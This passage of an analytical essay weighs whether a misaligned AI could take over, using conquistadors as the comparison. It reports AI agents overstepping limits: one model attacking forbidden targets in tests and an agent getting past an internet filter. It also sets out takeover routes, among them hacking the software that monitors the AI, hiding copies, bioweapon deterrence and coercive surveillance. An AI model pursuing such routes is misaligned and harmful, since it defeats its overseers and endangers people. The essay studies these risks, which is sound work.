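The largest uncertainty is whether AIs from different developers would join forces. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies would not protect people if the AIs had aims different from ours and were willing to coordinate. The relevant comparison would then be between all AIs and all humans, in numbers and resources. His conclusion follows if the AIs do coordinate, but in that post he assumes this without arguing for it. AIs with different aims might have as much reason to fear one another as to fear people.

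In the end-2025 estimates, the force ratio depends on which developers' AIs act together. If a misaligned AI controlled all of OpenAI's chips and the other four developers' AIs opposed it, they would have 2.5 times its computing power. If all five developers' AIs joined together, the rest of the world would have about 1.6 times their computing power, but much of that would be in use for other work.

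## Whether an AI's edge would exceed the conquistadors'

An AI would start without horses, swords or guns, so it would have no direct counterpart to most of what made 300 Spaniards dangerous at Tlaxcala. But it would think faster than Cortés, know far more about the people it faced, and be able to copy itself. The table compares a conquistador who has just landed with an AI that has just turned against its developers and controls only the machines it runs on.

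| | The Spaniards | The AI | Better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Steel, horses, a few guns | None, unless people have connected some to it | Spaniards |
| Speed of thought | The same as their opponents' | Several times faster at tasks it can do | AI |
| Information about the opponent | Almost none on arrival | Much of what people have published, but little local knowledge | AI |
| Experience | Years of war and colonisation | No conquests, but a lot of practice at tasks with checkable answers | Spaniards |
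| Coordination | A few hundred men who often quarrelled | Thousands of copies that can share messages and mistakes | Probably the AI |
| Supply | Little ammunition, food from allies | Electricity and chips that people provide | Spaniards |
| Vulnerability | Armour and immunity to smallpox | No disease, but its owners can inspect it, retrain it or switch it off | Depends on whether the owners notice |

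The AI does better than the conquistadors in most of the mental parts of this comparison and worse in the physical ones. One weakness may be enough for it to lose, so we can't judge its edge by counting rows. For example, a company might be able to switch off every copy of its AI in an afternoon, whereas no Aztec could have stopped every Spaniard at once.

### Weapons an AI would have to borrow or invent

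In his 2020 talk, Kokotajlo described Spanish armour as "similar but better" than what the Aztecs had. He thought modest improvements to modern equipment could matter just as much. His main example was a rifle with a camera that fires only when the bullet will hit. A soldier could sweep it across a target, or hold it around a corner without exposing his head. Such rifles would also make covering fire more effective, so their users could move more freely. Even so, he expected an AI takeover to be mostly non-military.

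Cortés landed with his swords already made, but an AI that had designed a better rifle would still need a factory to build it and soldiers to carry it. Its edge in weapons would therefore depend on its allies from the start.

An AI might make up for this by inventing things very quickly. "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of the 2024 forecast *Situational Awareness*, claims that superintelligent AI could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If an AI speeds up its weapons development by a factor of $k$ while everyone else continues at the ordinary pace, its lead after $t$ years is $(k-1)t$ years. A tenfold speed-up would give it a 20-year lead in a little over two years, while a twofold speed-up would take 20 years to do so.

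The best evidence so far suggests a speedup closer to twofold, and it comes from AI research, which needs much less manufacturing than weapons do. METR studied Anthropic's internal work for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. People still directed the work. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company as a whole sped up far less.

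METR's overall estimate of the speed-up was wider, at 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed about 80% of this to AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

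Some proposed technologies would avoid the need for factories. Carl Shulman told Patel that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI takeover, had talked about molecular machines, and more recently about engineered organisms that could do similar work. Organisms reproduce, so an AI that could design and control them would quickly have a large physical force. That would be a much greater edge than steel and horses, but nobody knows whether it is possible. Shulman therefore emphasises methods that need less invention. In the simplest, people automate their armed forces to keep up with their rivals, and the machines later disobey an order.

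### Speed, coordination and knowledge

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully. This is partly because they have less to look up and often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly. Cortés had no comparable advantage over the Aztecs, who could think and react as quickly as he could.

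Speed could also change how a force is organised. A podcast guest quoted by Luisa Rodriguez argues that armies have squads, platoons and battalions mainly because no human commander could directly command 10,000 soldiers. An AI might be able to direct that many machines at once, without several layers of officers. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, where one agent assigned work to hundreds of others, is some evidence of large-scale coordination. But those agents were working on computers, and the cooperation was uneven.

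An AI would also know much more than the Spaniards did when they landed. Cortés needed two interpreters to find out who hated the Aztecs. A modern AI already knows the major languages and a lot of history, law and politics. Shulman expects a capable AI to hack systems for private information too, such as the locations of individual leaders.

An AI's weakness is local knowledge. METR notes that most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project, while its own test tasks are self-contained. It therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as what a new employee could do in two hours. An AI that breaks into a power company is in a similar position, facing engineers who may have worked there for 20 years.

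Kokotajlo conjectured that an AI might learn about an unfamiliar world as quickly as Cortés did. ARC-AGI-3 tests a simple version of this skill by putting an AI in a game it has never seen, without instructions, and checking whether it can work out the rules and the goal. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7% on the standard version, which removes that memory. With its memory, it used fewer moves than a typical person on 96% of the levels.

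That is impressive, since people solve nearly all of these games and Astra nearly matched them under the more favourable conditions. But the games have fixed rules, and players don't have to judge whether a ruler is lying. The Spaniards gained their experience in the Caribbean and Europe, where mistakes could kill them. AI developers could give a model millions of simulated campaigns, but a simulation of politics would be only as accurate as its builders' understanding of how people behave.

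### What people could do to an AI

AI developers can partly see what an AI is thinking and change its aims before they deploy it, which Velázquez could not do with Cortés before he sailed. Shulman told Patel in 2023 that the chance of a forcible AI takeover was one in four or one in five, but he also gave one of the fullest accounts of why an attempt might fail.

Shulman thinks a misaligned AI's position would be "wildly harder than any historical human revolution or coup", mainly because of training. Developers repeatedly adjust a model's weights so that it gives answers people rate highly. A misaligned AI would have to keep doing good work throughout, even if the work was a plan for suppressing an AI rebellion. Developers could also stage false opportunities to rebel and watch what it did, and they could reward it for proposing experiments that would expose its own plans.

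This works only as long as people can recognise good answers and a model can't reliably tell a test from a real situation. Shulman himself says a perfect AI might behave honestly only when it would otherwise get caught. He hopes that weaker systems will make mistakes first, and that people can use those mistakes to improve the tests before stronger systems arrive.

OpenAI did use the July attack in this way, building a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would attack targets it wasn't allowed to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. The company's own test of a failure it already knew about is weak evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour. Later that month, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during a training run.

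Retraining and inspection have a more serious weakness, because they both rely on computers. An AI that hacked the servers it runs on could change the programs that monitor it. People could then lose the advantage of owning the machines without noticing, because they might still receive reassuring reports. Shulman thinks this could be the moment when people lose to the AI, long before any robots or weapons are involved. He also thinks computer security is much worse than physical security.

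An AI that revealed itself early would be easier to stop. Shulman concedes that large server farms are easy to identify and that the earliest phase is the most dangerous one for the AI. Hiding a copy on a hard disk is easy, but running it may not be. In his example, a model with 80 terabytes of weights would need 1,000 leading chips, each with 80 gigabytes of fast memory, just to hold those weights. A smaller version could run on far fewer chips, but it would lose some of the original's abilities.

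People also have nuclear weapons and control nearly all industry. Shulman gives two reasons why these advantages may protect them less than it seems. An AI that could create a devastating biological weapon might deter governments from destroying its servers. It might also be harder to deter, because developers routinely create and delete copies of a model, and its aims may not depend on any particular copy surviving. But if a war destroyed the power stations and chip factories, the AI would need to rebuild them without people, and Shulman accepts that with present technology this would take an enormous amount of equipment. Until the AI has much more compact equipment, it depends on the society it is attacking at least as much as Cortés depended on Tlaxcala.

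### Test results by November 2026

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work alone. The January 2026 version used 228 tasks, up from 170, according to METR (2026). Most involve software, machine learning or computer security.

By February, METR's task suite could no longer measure the best models accurately. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from five hours to 66 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could not tell where the model's limit was.

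In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

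Models did worse on the judgement tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that developers can train a model intensively when a computer can check its answers, as in mathematics and coding, but find this much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

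Astra's other scores are also uneven.

| What the AI has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Turn software flaws into working attacks | 100% |
| Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Complete realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Automate an office process with several steps | 41.4% |

Political strategy is more like designing a useful test than finding a bug. Cortés had to decide whom to trust, and he might not learn for months whether he was right. An AI cannot practise a real takeover thousands of times and keep whatever works. If AI judgement continues to improve more slowly than AI coding, an AI's edge may be largest in the parts of a conflict where the Spaniards needed the least diplomacy.

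Results from everyday work are weaker still. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmark scores would give about nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and he finds that the gap is growing.

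Part of the gap may arise because METR measures tasks by how long they take outsiders, and an expert who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold. The OpenAI figure also depends on Naam's own adjustment. Even a threefold gap is a good reason not to treat a benchmark result as a forecast of what an AI could do inside an unfamiliar organisation.

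Spending more on AI does not necessarily help either. METR compared six models with human volunteers who compete to shorten the training of a small language model. Each model could spend up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and that AI agents were better value only up to a budget of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cut training time by about 1% and 1.5%. They have since been overtaken, and the human cost is very uncertain, but on this task a larger AI budget was not a good substitute for better ideas. Running a million copies of an AI might not make up for a lack of better ideas either.

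### Why a lead in hacking is not a lead over a society

OpenAI classes Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which means it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, largely by itself. During testing, it found and used two unknown flaws in V8, which runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI restricts the most dangerous abilities to a small group of approved users. In this one field, Astra may well have a larger edge over most defenders than the Spaniards had over the Tlaxcalans.

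But a society can respond to a break-in by disconnecting machines, restoring backups, arresting accomplices and warning other countries. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists difficulties that METR itself says are mostly missing from its tests. In those tests, the AI does not have to compete or cooperate with anyone, it rarely has to ration anything, and a mistake seldom ruins its chances. A takeover would involve all of these difficulties.

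The cost of mistakes makes a particularly large difference. Suppose an AI had to complete ten separate tasks in a row, each long enough that it succeeds half the time. Its chance of completing all ten is

$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.1\%$$

An AI that had to complete ten independent tasks, with an 80% chance at each, would succeed at all of them about 11% of the time. If it could try each task five times without anyone noticing, even a 50% chance per attempt would give it a 73% chance overall. Secrecy could therefore help it more than greater skill.

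That calculation assumes every attempt is independent, which METR's results contradict. When METR gave a GPT-5 agent tasks close to its time horizon, it always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With those proportions, even unlimited attempts would give it less than a 2% chance of completing ten randomly chosen tasks. A real AI would not choose its tasks at random, and it might find a route consisting only of tasks it could do. To prevent this, defenders would have to make sure every route included at least one task it could not do.

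Hacking would matter most where one system controls many others. Pizarro needed to capture only the Inca emperor because the whole empire obeyed him, and an AI might get a similar result by compromising the software that oversees all its copies. Breaking into a hospital or a bank could do terrible damage, but the AI would gain much less from it because nobody would start taking its orders.

### Winning battles and holding territory

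Shulman's casualty ratio of 100 to 1 for the American-led invasions of Iraq is about right for 1991 but probably too high for 2003. Nobody has a reliable count of the Iraqi dead in either war. In 1991, the coalition lost fewer than 300 people from all causes, and common estimates of Iraqi military deaths run from about 20,000 to 35,000, which gives a ratio between 70 and 120. In the 2003 invasion, the coalition lost around 170 people before the end of April, and estimates of 5,000 to 11,000 Iraqi military deaths give a ratio of roughly 30 to 65.

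Even the lower figures exceed the 20 or 25 opponents that the Spaniards claimed for each man they lost at Tlaxcala. An army with an edge of 100 could beat 100 times its number under Lanchester's linear law, but only ten times its number under the square law.

But the 2003 invasion was the easier part of that war. About 140 Americans died in it, compared with more than 4,000 in the occupation that followed. After Iraq's army broke up, the Americans faced roadside bombs and ambushes from insurgents they often could not identify.

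Patel raised this problem with two other wars. The Taliban used rifles designed five or six decades earlier, lost more people than the Americans did, and still won in Afghanistan. The Vietcong also won with old weapons and the backing of a much poorer society. If a lead of several decades was not enough to hold either country, the 20-year lead in the earlier calculation would not be enough by itself to hold the world.

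Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in both wars but, under ethical, legal and political constraints, could not suppress violence by people who blended into the population. He thinks an AI would be exceptionally good at suppressing such violence. Billions of smartphones already carry cameras and microphones, and an AI could analyse what they recorded. A sufficiently ruthless AI could force people to carry a device that would kill them if they rebelled. He concludes that an insurgency would come too late to stop an AI takeover.

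This reply is strongest after the AI has won most of the conflict, because Shulman assumes that governments have surrendered and that the AI controls the skies. Before then, people could throw away their phones, cut power to the networks or attack the machines that came to arrest them. A camera may reveal which house a rebel is in, but a soldier, a robot or a missile still has to get there.

Surveillance on this scale would also take a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate was that OpenAI could have run the equivalent of 7 million workers in late 2025. If all of them watched the world's 8 billion people, each would have to watch about 1,140, which allows 25 seconds per person in an eight-hour day. Simpler programs could make the task possible by picking out the suspicious recordings and sending only those to the more capable system. But such programs make mistakes, and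 if they wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, the AI would have 8 million false alarms to check.

The AI's need for people would also limit how ruthless it could be. Patel notes that occupying powers have usually wanted to keep the population alive because much of a territory's value lies in its people. An AI would have this reason for restraint unless it could run factories and power stations by itself. As long as it needed human engineers, people who could repair power transformers, for example, could bargain with it.

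The Americans could go home from Vietnam and Afghanistan, and their opponents won partly by outlasting the American public's willingness to continue. An AI that had openly attacked humanity could expect people to shut it down if it gave up, so resisters could not rely on it losing patience and would have to destroy something it needed. Manco and his successors held out in Vilcabamba for 35 years without threatening the silver, ports or cities that Spain depended on, and they never regained the empire.
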